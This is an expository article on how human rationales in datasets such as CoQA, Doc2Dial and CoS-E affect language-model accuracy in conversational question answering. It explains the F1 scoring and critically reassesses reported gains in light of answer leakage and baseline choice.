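# Human rationales and the accuracy of language models on conversational questions

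## What a rationale is, how a model can be given one, and how the gain is measured

In conversational question answering, a computer program reads a text and answers a series of questions about it, where later questions depend on earlier ones. The task grew out of reading comprehension tests for machines, in which each question doesn't depend on the others. Most programs that do this today are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words.

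Some of the datasets researchers use to train and test these models also include a rationale for each answer, which is either a stretch of the text that a person marked as support for the answer or a justification that a person wrote. People tend to learn faster when a teacher explains why an answer is right, but it is less clear that models do. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) gave one reason for doubt, which is that large models already store so much knowledge, and infer so much about a task from its wording, that on some tasks a person may have nothing to add. Whether a rationale helps depends largely on what it consists of and when the model receives it.

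### A conversation about a birthday

The main dataset with both conversations and rationales is CoQA, from Stanford University (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018). One of its passages is a story about a woman called Jessica, who sits in her rocking chair on her eightieth birthday and waits for her family. The conversation begins by asking who had a birthday (Jessica), how old she would be (80) and whether she planned to have any visitors (yes). The fourth question is just "How many?" (three). To answer the fifth, "Who?" (Annie, Melanie and Josh), a reader needs the earlier questions as well as the passage.

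Reddy and colleagues measured this dependence by giving people 300 questions of one or two words and varying how much of the earlier conversation they could see. People scored 19.9 on F1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, when they saw none of it. They scored 79.8 with the previous question and answer, 85.3 with the last two turns, and 86.4 with the whole conversation. The questions therefore depend strongly on the earlier conversation, but mostly on its most recent turns. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that exploits this by putting the last few turns in front of the current question, which turns the task back into ordinary reading comprehension.

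The model receives the passage, all earlier questions with their answers, and the current question, which it must answer. CoQA's evaluation uses the human answers for the earlier turns. A model that gets "How many?" wrong is still given the answer "Three" before it answers "Who?", so one mistake does not lead to others as it could in a live conversation.

CoQA contains 127,000 questions from about 8,000 conversations, which average 15 turns each. The passages come from seven sources, including children's stories, news and school exams. The team used two of the seven, Reddit and science articles, only for testing. They collected the conversations by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One worker asked questions, and the software suggested a paraphrase whenever the questioner typed a word from the passage. The other worker highlighted a stretch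 of the passage as evidence, which the software copied into a box for the worker to edit into a natural answer. For "How many?", the worker highlighted the text that names the three visitors and shortened it to "Three".

Most edits were smaller than that. Workers changed something in 78% of answers, but even a capital letter or a full stop counts as a change. Two thirds of all answers appear word for word in the passage if case and punctuation are ignored, and most of the rest are "yes" or "no". *Conversational Machine Comprehension* (Gupta, Rawat and Yu, 2020) cites Mark Yatskar's estimate that a system that only picks out the best-matching stretch of text could reach 97.8 F1 on CoQA. Finding the right place in the passage is therefore a large part of the task, which is a good reason to expect human highlights to help.

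### Highlighted text and written explanations

CoQA's rationales are text that a person selected from the passage, with no explanation in the annotator's own words. For the question about Jessica's age, the rationale is "she was turning 80". For "How many?", it spans several sentences about Annie, Melanie and Josh but does not contain the number three. The annotator must have counted, but the data do not record that step. A written explanation would have included it, as in this invented example: "Annie, Melanie and Josh are all coming, which makes three people."

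Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets with human explanations and drew the same distinction between highlights and free-text explanations, with CoQA among the highlights. Their example comes from e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the first sentence, a white race dog runs on a track; in the second, a white race dog runs around his yard. The correct label is contradiction. The written explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", is general knowledge that neither sentence contains. A highlight can only direct attention to words the model already has, whereas a written explanation can add information from outside the text.

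Highlights may also leave out some of the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that annotators are usually asked for evidence that is short and sufficient to support the answer, and seldom for all of it. In the Jessica conversation, for example, the rationale for "yes, she planned to have visitors" is "Her granddaughter Annie was coming over", which is sufficient. But the passage also mentions Jessica's daughter and son-in-law, and either mention would have supported the same answer.

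Some papers use the word "rationale" more broadly. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reasoning steps from people or from models, and in its own experiments a model wrote them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which is about explaining a model's behaviour to its users, distinguishes highlights and natural language explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before its answer. A human rationale in CoQA or e-SNLI supports the correct answer and does not show how any model reached its answer. Results on model-written reasoning may not carry over to human rationales.

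### Four ways to supply a rationale

Hase and Bansal classify explanations by their role in the learning process. An explanation can be a target that the model learns to produce, an input that it reads, or a constraint on what it may learn. In studies of question answering, these uses take four forms.

A rationale can serve as an extra training signal. When the question about Jessica's age is used in training, for example, the model has to answer it and mark which words of the passage are evidence. The training procedure compares the answer with "80" and the marks with "she was turning 80", then adjusts the model to reduce both errors. After training, the model needs only the passage and the conversation. Practice in locating evidence is meant to improve the model's answers.

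A more direct method is to give the model the rationale along with the passage and the question when it answers. The drawback is that someone has to find the evidence for every new question, and by then has nearly answered it. Hase and Bansal warn that written explanations for question answering often reveal the answer outright (answer leakage), so work done by human labellers can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

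Researchers can also train a model to produce the rationale as text. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of an existing model to write a rationale followed by the answer, and another copy, with the same settings, to write the answer alone. Given a new question, the first copy writes its own rationale and then continues from it to an answer. No person has to annotate the question, but the model may write a bad rationale that leads it to a wrong answer.

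The last arrangement involves no training. A prompt, the text that a user gives to a model, can include several solved examples before the question the model has to answer. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which each example consisted of a question, an explanation and the correct answer. The human-written explanations came from e-SNLI and from ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions. The same few explained examples can be reused for any number of new questions.

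| Way of supplying the rationale | Where the human rationale enters | Usable when the new question has no annotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training signal | Training only | Yes |
| Part of the input at answering time | Next to the new question | No |
| Text the model learns to produce | Training only | Yes; the model writes its own |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Next to other, solved questions | Yes |

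Reddy and colleagues describe CoQA's rationales as optional help and withhold them at test time, when a model "needs to decide on the evidence by itself". A study that gives a model these rationales along with the question therefore measures how well the model answers after a person has located the evidence. The resulting score is useful, but it is not comparable with official CoQA scores.

### How CoQA scores an answer

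The simplest measure is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a human answer, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. It suits answers copied from a text. Reddy and colleagues dropped it for CoQA because workers could phrase their answers freely, and used F1 as the main measure. Both measures are still used.

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the human answer. Recall is the share of the words in the human answer that also occur in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean:

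F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose a model answers "Annie and Melanie" where the human answer is "Annie, Melanie and Josh". All three words of the model's answer occur in the human answer, so precision is 1. Three of the four words in the human answer occur in the model's, so recall is 0.75. The model's answer would score zero on exact match, but its F1 is 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86, which researchers usually write as 86.

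Neither figure is quite right for an answer that names two of the three visitors, and 86 seems too high. The word "and" raises the score; on the names alone, F1 would be 80. F1 can also be too low. Reddy and colleagues mention the question of whether a girl called Jenny liked her new room, to which people answered both "yes" and "she loved it". The two answers mean the same thing but share no words, so scoring one against the other gives zero.

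To soften this problem, the team collected three more answers to every development and test question, for a total of four. A person's answer can be compared only with the other three, so comparing a model's answer with all four would have given the model more chances of a match. The team therefore formed four groups of three, each leaving out a different answer. A model's answer receives its best F1 within each group, and its score for the question is the average over the groups. Suppose three people answered "Annie, Melanie and Josh" and one answered "Annie and Melanie". A model that answers "Annie and Melanie" matches perfectly in three of the groups and gets 86 in the fourth, for an average of about 96. The score for the whole dataset is the average over all questions.

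People score 88.8 on the test set by this method. This score measures how closely one person's wording agrees with that of others, and a model could score higher. On the development data, people scored above 95 on questions with "yes" or "no" answers but only 72.3 on questions that the passage does not answer. The best of the first models that Reddy and colleagues tried scored 65.4.

### Three ways to state a gain

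The gain from a rationale should be measured against the same model, trained or prompted in the same way, without the rationale. Dhaini and colleagues, for instance, compare a prompt whose examples include explanations with one whose examples do not. If they had compared the first prompt with one containing no examples, they would have credited the explanations with the effect of the examples themselves.

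Let B be the baseline score and R the score with rationales, both out of 100. The gain in points is R − B. The relative gain is (R − B) / B, the improvement as a fraction of the starting score. The share of error removed is (R − B) / (100 − B), the improvement as a fraction of what was missing. With two invented pairs of scores, the measures come apart:

| Baseline | With rationales | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of error removed |
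|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | 6 | 10% | 15% |
| 90 | 92 | 2 | 2.2% | 20% |

The model that started at 60 gained more in points and in relative terms, but the model that started at 90 had a larger share of its error removed. The choice of measure therefore matters in any comparison between model families, because older and smaller models start lower and have more points to gain.

The same gain can be stated correctly as very different numbers. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest on answering the last question of a conversation from given passages. The system, which chose among the answers of seven models, scored 0.783, against 0.639 for the strongest baseline. The paper reports this gain as 14.4 points and as a relative improvement of 22.5%. It also closes about 40% of the gap between the baseline and a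 perfect score.

A gain written with a percent sign may be in percentage points or relative to the starting score. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports that one search method improved F1 by 9.6% on the TopiOCQA dataset. The score rose from 33.9 to 43.5, which is a gain of 9.6 points and a relative gain of 28%.

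Points are the safest default because they don't require an assumption about the highest attainable score. The share of error removed assumes that score is 100, which is doubtful on CoQA. People score 88.8, so much of the remaining "error" for a model at 90 may be differences in wording. Under every measure, a small gain may be due to chance, because two runs of the same model can score differently when they use different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

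### Where current models stand

Models passed the human score on CoQA years ago. The leaderboard on Stanford NLP's *CoQA* page lists a system that scored 89.4 in March 2019 and two that scored 90.7, in September 2019 and April 2020. Its latest entry is from May 2020. These systems were trained on CoQA's training questions, whereas researchers now usually give a general-purpose model the passage and an instruction and see how it answers.

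Alushi and colleagues tested two fairly small open models on CoQA in 2026. Given the right passage, Llama 3 8B scored 83.9 and Gemma 3 27B scored 83.2. Without any passage they scored 28.9 and 17.2, so most of the score comes from reading the text rather than from what the models already knew. These scores are only loosely comparable with the human 88.8, because Alushi and colleagues took the best match among all the human answers, which is slightly more lenient than the official method. Neither model is close to the best of late 2026. Even so, by these figures a modern model can gain at most about 17 points from rationales on CoQA, half as many as the first CoQA models could, and some of those points reflect only how the answers are phrased.

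Newer tests focus on what CoQA mostly leaves out. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) contains 666 tasks from longer conversations, many of them with questions that the documents cannot answer or that lack a necessary detail. Given the relevant passages, the best model tested, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.76 with an automated judge, compared with 0.96 for the reference answers. Nearly all the models did badly on questions with a missing detail, which they tended to answer by guessing what the user meant instead of asking.

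Spreading a question over several conversational turns also lowers accuracy. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that require several facts and presented each one both as a single full question and as a series of clues over several turns. They tested ten models with seven methods for finding relevant documents. On average, F1 was 11.7% lower with the clues than with the full question, falling from 43.6 to 38.5. Part of the drop came from the document search, because reworded clues made poorer queries. In other cases, the search found the right evidence over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine it.

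## Training on the evidence people highlighted

Since CoQA came out in 2018, researchers have used its highlights to train models that then answer new questions without them. Few also trained the same model without the highlights as a baseline.

### The two-step system of 2018

Reddy and colleagues combined two existing models, DrQA and PGNet (pointer-generator network). DrQA picks out one stretch of the passage as its answer. PGNet writes an answer word by word and can copy words from its input. In the combined model, DrQA finds the evidence and PGNet turns it into an answer.

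DrQA learns to select the human answer if it occurs inside the text a person highlighted, and the whole highlight if it doesn't. For the question about Jessica's age, it learns to select "80". For "How many?", it learns to select the sentences about Annie, Melanie and Josh. PGNet receives the question and the selected text, and learns to write "Three". PGNet is trained with the correct selections but has to use DrQA's own selections on new questions.

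The two-step system scored 65.1 F1 on the test set, against 44.1 for PGNet alone and 52.6 for DrQA alone. These gaps of 21 and 12.5 points do not isolate the gain from rationales. DrQA alone can only copy from the passage, so it nearly always fails when the answer is "yes" or "no" (on the development set it scored 7.9 and 18.4 on these). Reddy and colleagues also added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of every passage so that DrQA could select them. This version, called augmented DrQA, scored 65.4 without the second step, slightly more than the two-step system.

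The comparison with PGNet doesn't isolate the effect of the highlights either, because the two-step system also adds a second model. Augmented DrQA isn't a baseline without rationales, because when an answer occurred several times in a passage, the team used the highlight to decide which occurrence DrQA should learn to select.

The second step did help on some questions. For answers that don't appear in the passage, the two systems had these F1 scores on the development set:

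| Type of answer | Augmented DrQA | DrQA + PGNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.2 | 72.5 | 97.7 |
| No | 64.0 | 57.5 | 96.8 |
| Passage text, reworded | 37.6 | 32.3 | 77.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.3 |
| Choice between options in the question | 0.0 | 46.4 | 94.3 |

In one counting question, the two-step system selected "current affairs, politics, and culture" and answered "three". Asked in another question whether something would help or hurt people's memory of an event, it selected a clause about an obsession that "may prevent their brains from remembering" and answered "hurt". A model that only copies from the passage can't reliably answer either kind of question. But counting and choice questions make up only about 2% of CoQA, so these improvements add roughly half a point to the overall score. The system lost about a point and a half on the other three types. Its other advantage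 is that it shows users a piece of evidence they can check for every answer.

### Rationale tagging

A year later, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019) at the Chinese company ZhuiYi Technology used the highlights in a way that is much easier to evaluate. In *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering*, they started from RoBERTa, an improved version of Google's language model BERT. Their baseline gives each token (a word or part of a word) in the passage one score for being the start of the answer and one for being the end. It also scores "yes", "no" and "unknown" as alternatives to copying an answer from the passage.

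Rationale tagging adds another output, which estimates the probability that each token belongs to the human highlight. RoBERTa represents token t as a list of numbers, hₜ, and the new output turns this into a probability pₜ:

pₜ = sigmoid(w₂ · ReLU(W₁hₜ))

W₁ and w₂ are learned weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

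Training then compares these probabilities with the highlight. Let yₜ be 1 if the person highlighted token t and 0 if not, and let T be the number of tokens. The tagging loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is

tagging loss = −(1/T) Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

A highlighted token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gives it 0.1. The model learns both tasks at once by minimising a weighted sum:

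total loss = answer loss + β × tagging loss

Ju and colleagues set β to 5. Both outputs depend on the same hₜ, so learning to tag the evidence also changes the representation the model uses to pick its answer.

The tags also feed directly into the choice between "yes", "no" and "unknown". The model multiplies each token's representation by its probability, uses the result to compute a weight aₜ for the token, and takes a weighted sum over the passage:

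rₜ = pₜhₜ

aₜ = softmax(v · ReLU(Vrₜ))

r* = Σₜ aₜhₜ

V and v are further learned weights, and softmax makes the aₜ sum to 1. The model joins r*, a summary of the passage that depends on the tags, to RoBERTa's usual summary of the whole input before it scores the three options. This matters for CoQA because about a fifth of its answers are "yes" or "no".

With tagging, F1 on the development set rose from 89.5 to 90.0. Ju and colleagues put the ceiling for a system that copies its answers from the passage at 95.1, counting all four human answers. The gain closes about 9% of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling, or 6% if Yatskar's estimate of 97.8 is right. It closes about 5% of the gap to a perfect score of 100.

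Other additions, which need no human evidence, helped about as much. Adversarial training, which trains the model on slightly distorted inputs, added another 0.7 points. Knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to imitate earlier models' outputs, added 0.3. With these and a final correction step for choice questions, a single model reached 91.3 on the development set.

The half point measures only part of the annotation's value, because the baseline had already used the annotation. Ju and colleagues searched inside the highlight for the words closest to the human answer, and trained the baseline to copy them. If the number 80 occurred twice in a passage, the baseline would learn to select the one that the annotator had marked. Without the highlights, they would have had to search the whole passage, and the baseline might have scored lower.

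Half a point may also overstate the benefit of the new labels, because tagging added new layers too and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Testing a version with the same layers but no tagging loss would have separated them. The results include only one figure per condition and no measure of variation between seeds, so it is unclear whether half a point is more than noise.

In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) later added rationale tagging to BERT and RoBERTa to run deletion tests on them. On CoQA's development set, BERT-large scored 80.7 and RoBERTa-large scored 87.0. They also trained XLNet without tagging. Its large version scored 86.3, and its base version scored 82.5, compared with 80.3 for RoBERTa-base. XLNet also had separate outputs for numbers and for choice questions,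 so these scores don't show what tagging contributed to any of the models.

### A direct comparison on yes/no questions

The cleanest result on CoQA comes from *A Self-Training Method for Machine Reading Comprehension with Soft Evidence Extraction* (Niu, Jiao and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about doing without human labels. It uses only CoQA's yes/no questions, each with the earlier turns of its conversation. The model represents the text with BERT-base, gives every sentence in the passage a weight, and answers from the weighted combination.

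Without evidence labels, the model learns these weights only from whether its answers are right. With them, training adds a second loss that is smallest when all the weight falls on the sentence the annotator marked. The model is otherwise the same, so the version trained without labels is a proper baseline. Adding the labels raised accuracy on the development set from 78.8% to 82.0%, which removed 15% of the errors.

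Niu and colleagues also tried three ways to label evidence without human annotators. The first was a hand-written rule based on how rare the shared words are. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error which sentences lead to correct answers. The third was their own method, self-training, in which the model labels the evidence itself, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains again on those.

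| Source of evidence labels | Correct answers (%) | Top-weighted sentence matches the human evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 20.0 |
| Hand-written rule | 78.1 | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 5.2 |
| Self-training | 80.5 | 39.9 |
| Human highlights | 82.0 | 53.6 |

Self-training needed no annotation and achieved just over half of the gain from human highlights, falling 1.5 points short. In the table, better evidence didn't always come with better answers. The rule nearly doubled how often the model gave most weight to the right sentence, but accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose slightly with reinforcement learning, even though the evidence became much worse.

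The gain almost disappeared when Niu and colleagues replaced BERT-base with RoBERTa-large, a stronger model. Self-training raised its accuracy only from 92.6% to 92.7%. They suggest there was little room to improve, or that stronger models don't need the evidence because they are better at exploiting biases in the data.

Having less room to improve can't fully explain RoBERTa's small gain. Self-training removed 8% of BERT's errors, and removing the same share of RoBERTa's would have added 0.6 points instead of 0.1. Before self-training, RoBERTa gave most weight to the marked sentence only 13.8% of the time, less often than BERT, yet it got far more answers right. It may still have used the evidence, because the model mixes information between sentences before it computes these weights. Niu and colleagues did not train RoBERTa on the human highlights, so the half point from Ju and colleagues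 is the only figure for the effect of doing so.

### Conversations about government documents

Doc2Dial, another conversational dataset with highlights, has about 4,800 dialogues between a user and an agent, based on web pages from US public services such as the Social Security Administration. The annotations mark the phrases in the document that support each turn. The agent's replies are full sentences, so researchers evaluate them with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a reply shares with a human one.

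In *Cascaded Span Extraction and Response Generation for Document-Grounded Dialog*, Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2021) used a two-step design much like the one from 2018. They trained RoBERTa to find the marked phrase and BART, a model that writes text, to compose a reply from it. As a baseline, they trained BART to reply from the full document. The two-step system scored 39.6 BLEU on the validation data, compared with 32.9 for the baseline. On the test data, which included documents on a subject absent from training, the two-step system scored 39.1 and the baseline 28.1.

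These gains of 6.7 and 11 points are the largest on conversational data, but they probably overstate what the highlights contributed. BART could read at most 1,024 tokens. The documents average 991 tokens and the conversation also has to fit, so the baseline often lost the end of the document, which sometimes contained the answer. The two-step system avoided this by passing on only a short phrase. Any method of shortening the document, including one that needed no human labels, might have produced some of the same gain.

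It seems clear that finding the right phrase improves the reply. The score rose from 39.6 to 41.2 when several models chose the phrase together, and to 46.2 when BART received the phrase the annotator had marked. Adding the section title or ten tokens on either side made no difference, which suggests the highlights usually contained enough information.

Later work on Doc2Dial mostly looked for better ways to use the highlights. In *UniGDD*, Gao, Zhang and Lam (2022) trained a single T5 model to write the supporting phrase and then the reply. The base version scored 42.8 BLEU, against 40.7 for a two-step system that used RoBERTa and a T5 of the same size. Both systems learned from the highlights, so the 2.1-point difference measures the benefit of combining the steps. The ablations in *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* (2023) vary the pre-training data and the loss functions.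 Neither paper compares a model trained on the highlights with the same model trained without them, and there don't appear to be any such comparisons from 2023 to 2026 that use conversational data.

### How much highlights could help at best

Researchers working with non-conversational datasets have tried to predict whether a dataset's highlights are worth training on. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained BERT in the usual way and then tested it on the highlighted text alone. If accuracy rises when the other text is removed, a model that learns to find the same evidence should be able to improve too.

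They applied this to three datasets. MultiRC asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, FEVER asks whether a Wikipedia extract supports a claim, and e-SNLI contains the sentence pairs with both highlights and written explanations. They then trained models made of two BERTs, one to select the evidence and the other to answer from it. The figures are accuracies in percent:

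| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, highlights only | Trained on highlights, plain version | Trained on highlights, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Plain training on the highlights made the model worse on two of the three datasets. One reason is that the second BERT never saw text that the first had failed to select. When Carton and colleagues removed tokens from the MultiRC highlights, the highlights lost their advantage over the full text once about 40% of their tokens were missing. Adding irrelevant tokens did much less harm. They therefore changed the training to penalize leaving out evidence more than including too much text. They also had the model select whole sentences on MultiRC and FEVER, and marked the selected text as important instead of hiding everything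 else.

These changes produced gains of 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, reducing the error by about 10%, 13% and 4%. The first two gains are statistically significant and the third is not. All three may be somewhat inflated, because each best version came from a search over 72 combinations of settings (36 for e-SNLI), while the baseline was a single standard model. The MultiRC result has some independent support from Niu and colleagues, who found that human evidence labels raised their BERT model's F1 over all the answer options from 68.1 to 70.9 on the same dataset, although self-training did equally well on that measure.

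Some of the highlights were inadequate. In one MultiRC example, the question is what Mandy likes to do and the proposed answer is "making pictures of baseball". The text says that she likes making pictures of flowers, but the annotator didn't highlight those words, and the models got the question wrong when they saw only the highlight. Carton and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by training only on highlights from which the model could answer correctly. This didn't help, possibly because it left too little training data.

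The estimate ranked the datasets roughly correctly by how much accuracy could improve, with MultiRC first, but it isn't a strict limit on the improvement. On FEVER, the highlights alone gave a slightly lower score than the full text, yet training on them still helped. On e-SNLI, the estimate changed completely when Carton and colleagues also trained BERT on highlighted text. BERT was then almost always right from the highlights alone. They attribute this to the annotation rules, which differed between the three labels, so that the choice of highlighted words could reveal the answer.

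More recent evidence casts further doubt on this kind of forecast. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested four small models of similar size on six datasets, none of them conversational, with three seeds for each. BERT and its modern successor ModernBERT read a text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo read from left to right, as GPT models do. Kamp and colleagues trained the models' attention weights to match the highlights instead of adding a tagging output. These weights control how strongly each token influences the others.

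The effect of training on highlights varied by task and model, and no model family gained consistently. BERT did benefit when recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data. Kamp and colleagues also measured how much each model's confidence in the correct label changed when it was given only the highlight, and found that this did not predict whether training on highlights would help. Their measure applies the same idea as Carton and colleagues' but uses confidence instead of accuracy, and they tested it on more datasets and kinds of model.

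## Giving the rationale with the question

A model trained on highlights still has to find the evidence for each new question. Giving it the human highlight along with the question would be more direct. For the question about Jessica's age, for example, the highlight is "she was turning 80".

No published study appears to have tested this on CoQA, or on another conversational dataset, with several model families and several seeds for each. We therefore don't yet know how much the highlights would help each family, or whether the gain would exceed the variation between runs. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from multiple-choice questions with written explanations and from questions about long documents.

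### The nearest experiments on conversations

Daheim and colleagues came closest, using the Doc2Dial conversations about government documents. Their BART model scored 13.3 BLEU points higher when given the phrase an annotator had marked than when given the full document. This result comes from only one model, though, and part of the gap arose because the longer documents didn't fit in BART's input.

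*An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* (2019) has a more suitable design. It reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds for three models (FlowQA, BERT and SDNet) on CoQA and a similar dataset, QuAC. But the human evidence in its experiments is for earlier questions in the conversation. This would happen to help with "Who?", because the highlight for "How many?" already covers the three names. In general, though, the model still has to find the evidence for the current question.

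People can also help a model by rewriting the question. For *CoQAR* (2022), annotators rewrote CoQA's questions to make sense without the conversation, so that "Who?" might become "Who was coming to visit Jessica?" The paper cites an earlier experiment on CANARD, another dataset of rewritten questions, in which human rewriting raised F1 from 53.65 to 57.12. This 3.5-point gain removed about 7% of the error, and it came from clarifying the question rather than from showing the model where the answer is.

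Researchers at the University of Liège have worked on finding the evidence automatically, so that nobody has to mark it for each new question. In *Exploration of Closed-Domain Question Answering Explainability Methods With a Sentence-Level Rationale Dataset*, Pirenne, Mokeddem and colleagues marked the sentences that support the answers to 1,595 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and responses. Each question stands alone, with no conversation. The passages average 7.7 sentences, of which about two are evidence.

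They scored each method by dividing the amount of text that both the method and the human selected by the amount that at least one of them selected. A method that selects only one of two equally long evidence sentences scores 0.5. The best method, a fine-tuned Gemma model that judged one sentence at a time, scored 0.79, compared with 0.66 for simple word matching.

Both methods use the correct answer to look for the evidence, so they can explain an answer but can't help a model reach it. When a Gemma model had to produce the answer itself, the overlap was at most 0.61. All the methods did worse on longer passages. Pirenne and colleagues didn't test whether the selected sentences would help a model answer.

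### When the rationale states the answer

Gains from written explanations are often much larger, but many of these explanations give the answer away. CoS-E, a dataset that Rajani, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2019, contains common-sense questions with several answer options and a human explanation of the right one. One question asks where a cheap book will be found. The options are a bookstore, a classroom, a discount store, a school room and a bedside table, and the explanation is "discount shop retail shop". Only one option contains the word "discount", so a reader could choose correctly without seeing the question, and a model could do so without knowing anything about books or prices.

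Another question is what would no longer be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its shape. The explanation is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", and the correct option is "full of air". In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) classify this explanation as one that adds knowledge without leaking the answer. A person would have to apply the general statement to the ball. But "air" occurs in only one of the five options, so matching words would also lead to the correct answer here.

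To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues showed people 100 explanations and the answer options, but hid the questions. People could reply that they couldn't tell, but they chose the correct answer for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of those from ECQA, a later and more careful set for the same kind of question. ECQA's explanations are more informative, but they also include reasons why each option is right or wrong. Leakage is a problem when researchers use an explanation to test whether a model has understood something, but not when the explanation is meant for people, who usually want to be told the answer.

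CoQA's highlights also often contain the answer, as "she was turning 80" does. But the passage already contains the same words, so the highlight adds only their location. The model still has to trim the highlight, because copying all four words would give it an F1 of 40 against "80". To answer "How many?", it would also have to count.

One way to control for leakage is to mask the answer wherever it appears in the rationale. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation system, does this before testing how much a rationale helps. Masking wouldn't suit many CoQA questions. For example, "she was turning" with the number removed is no longer evidence of Jessica's age.

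Researchers can also leave the answer in the rationale and describe the result as an upper limit. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) does this for A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions about images with human rationales. One experiment checks whether any content word of a model's answer appears in a rationale. The paper calls the rationales "answer-derived" and says that a deployed system could not achieve the result, since a new question would come without rationales.

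A rationale may also sway a model without being good evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), models rated an answer's plausibility before and after reading a machine-written argument for it. The arguments raised the ratings of both right and wrong answers. Human rationales in these datasets always support the correct answer, so a model that accepts any rationale it is given will score well.

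### What the reported gains of 47% and 57% measure

Sun and colleagues tested explanations as input to T5-base, a fairly small Google model. They trained one version to choose an answer from the question and the options alone, and gave other versions explanations as well for between 5% and 100% of the training questions. They report in the paper's summary that, after controlling for leakage, using explanations for 5% of the training questions improved performance by 47.22% on CoS-E and 57.14% on ECQA.

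The 5% refers only to training. Every test question behind these two figures came with its own human explanation. Both percentages are relative gains, and the underlying accuracies are as follows (the ECQA pair is the one in the results that yields 57.14%):

| | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 59 with informative, non-leaking explanations | Full test set, with explanation sentences shuffled |
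| Trained without explanations | 40.68% | 54.95% |
| Trained with explanations for 5% of questions | 59.89% | 86.35% |
| Gain in points | 19.2 | 31.4 |
| Relative gain | 47.2% | 57.1% |

The CoS-E result amounts to a rise from 24 to about 35 correct answers out of 59. It is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, or about three questions.

The 47% also depends on an unusual baseline, a model that had never seen an explanation in training but received them in the test. The explanations lowered its accuracy. It scored 40.68% with them, but 57.00% on the full test set when it received only questions and options, as in training. In the first version of the paper, Sun and colleagues said they were leaving this model out of the comparison because its lack of training on explanations made its scores hard to interpret.

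The ECQA gain is 29.4 points instead of 31.4 when measured against the proper baseline of 57.00%, and it removes 68% of the errors. The CoS-E gain can't be corrected this way because the paper doesn't report the question-only score for those 59 questions. If that score was also about 57%, the gain was only three points, well within the variation between seeds.

The ECQA figure includes explanations that leak the answer. Sun and colleagues only shuffled the sentences in each explanation, which doesn't remove the answer. They did this because ECQA's annotators always began with the correct option, and shuffling removed that shortcut. A model trained on 5% of the explanations in their original order scored 93.9% when the test explanations had the same order but 76.7% when they were shuffled, evidently because it had learned to rely on the first sentence.

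A more informative test came from sorting all 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set by hand. The accuracies below are for models trained with CoS-E explanations, again with an explanation for every test question:

| Type of explanation | Test questions | Trained with 5% of explanations | Trained with all explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, no leak | 59 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Adds knowledge, leaks | 82 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
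| Adds nothing, no leak | 533 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Adds nothing, leaks | 547 | 89.0 | 96.3 |

Explanations that neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge left accuracy close to 57%. One was just "This word is most relevant". Explanations that leaked the answer raised accuracy to about 90% or higher, whether or not they added knowledge. Over the whole set, training with all the explanations raised accuracy from 57.0% to 78.5%. If the question-only model does about equally well on all four groups, roughly 95% of that gain comes from the leaking explanations.

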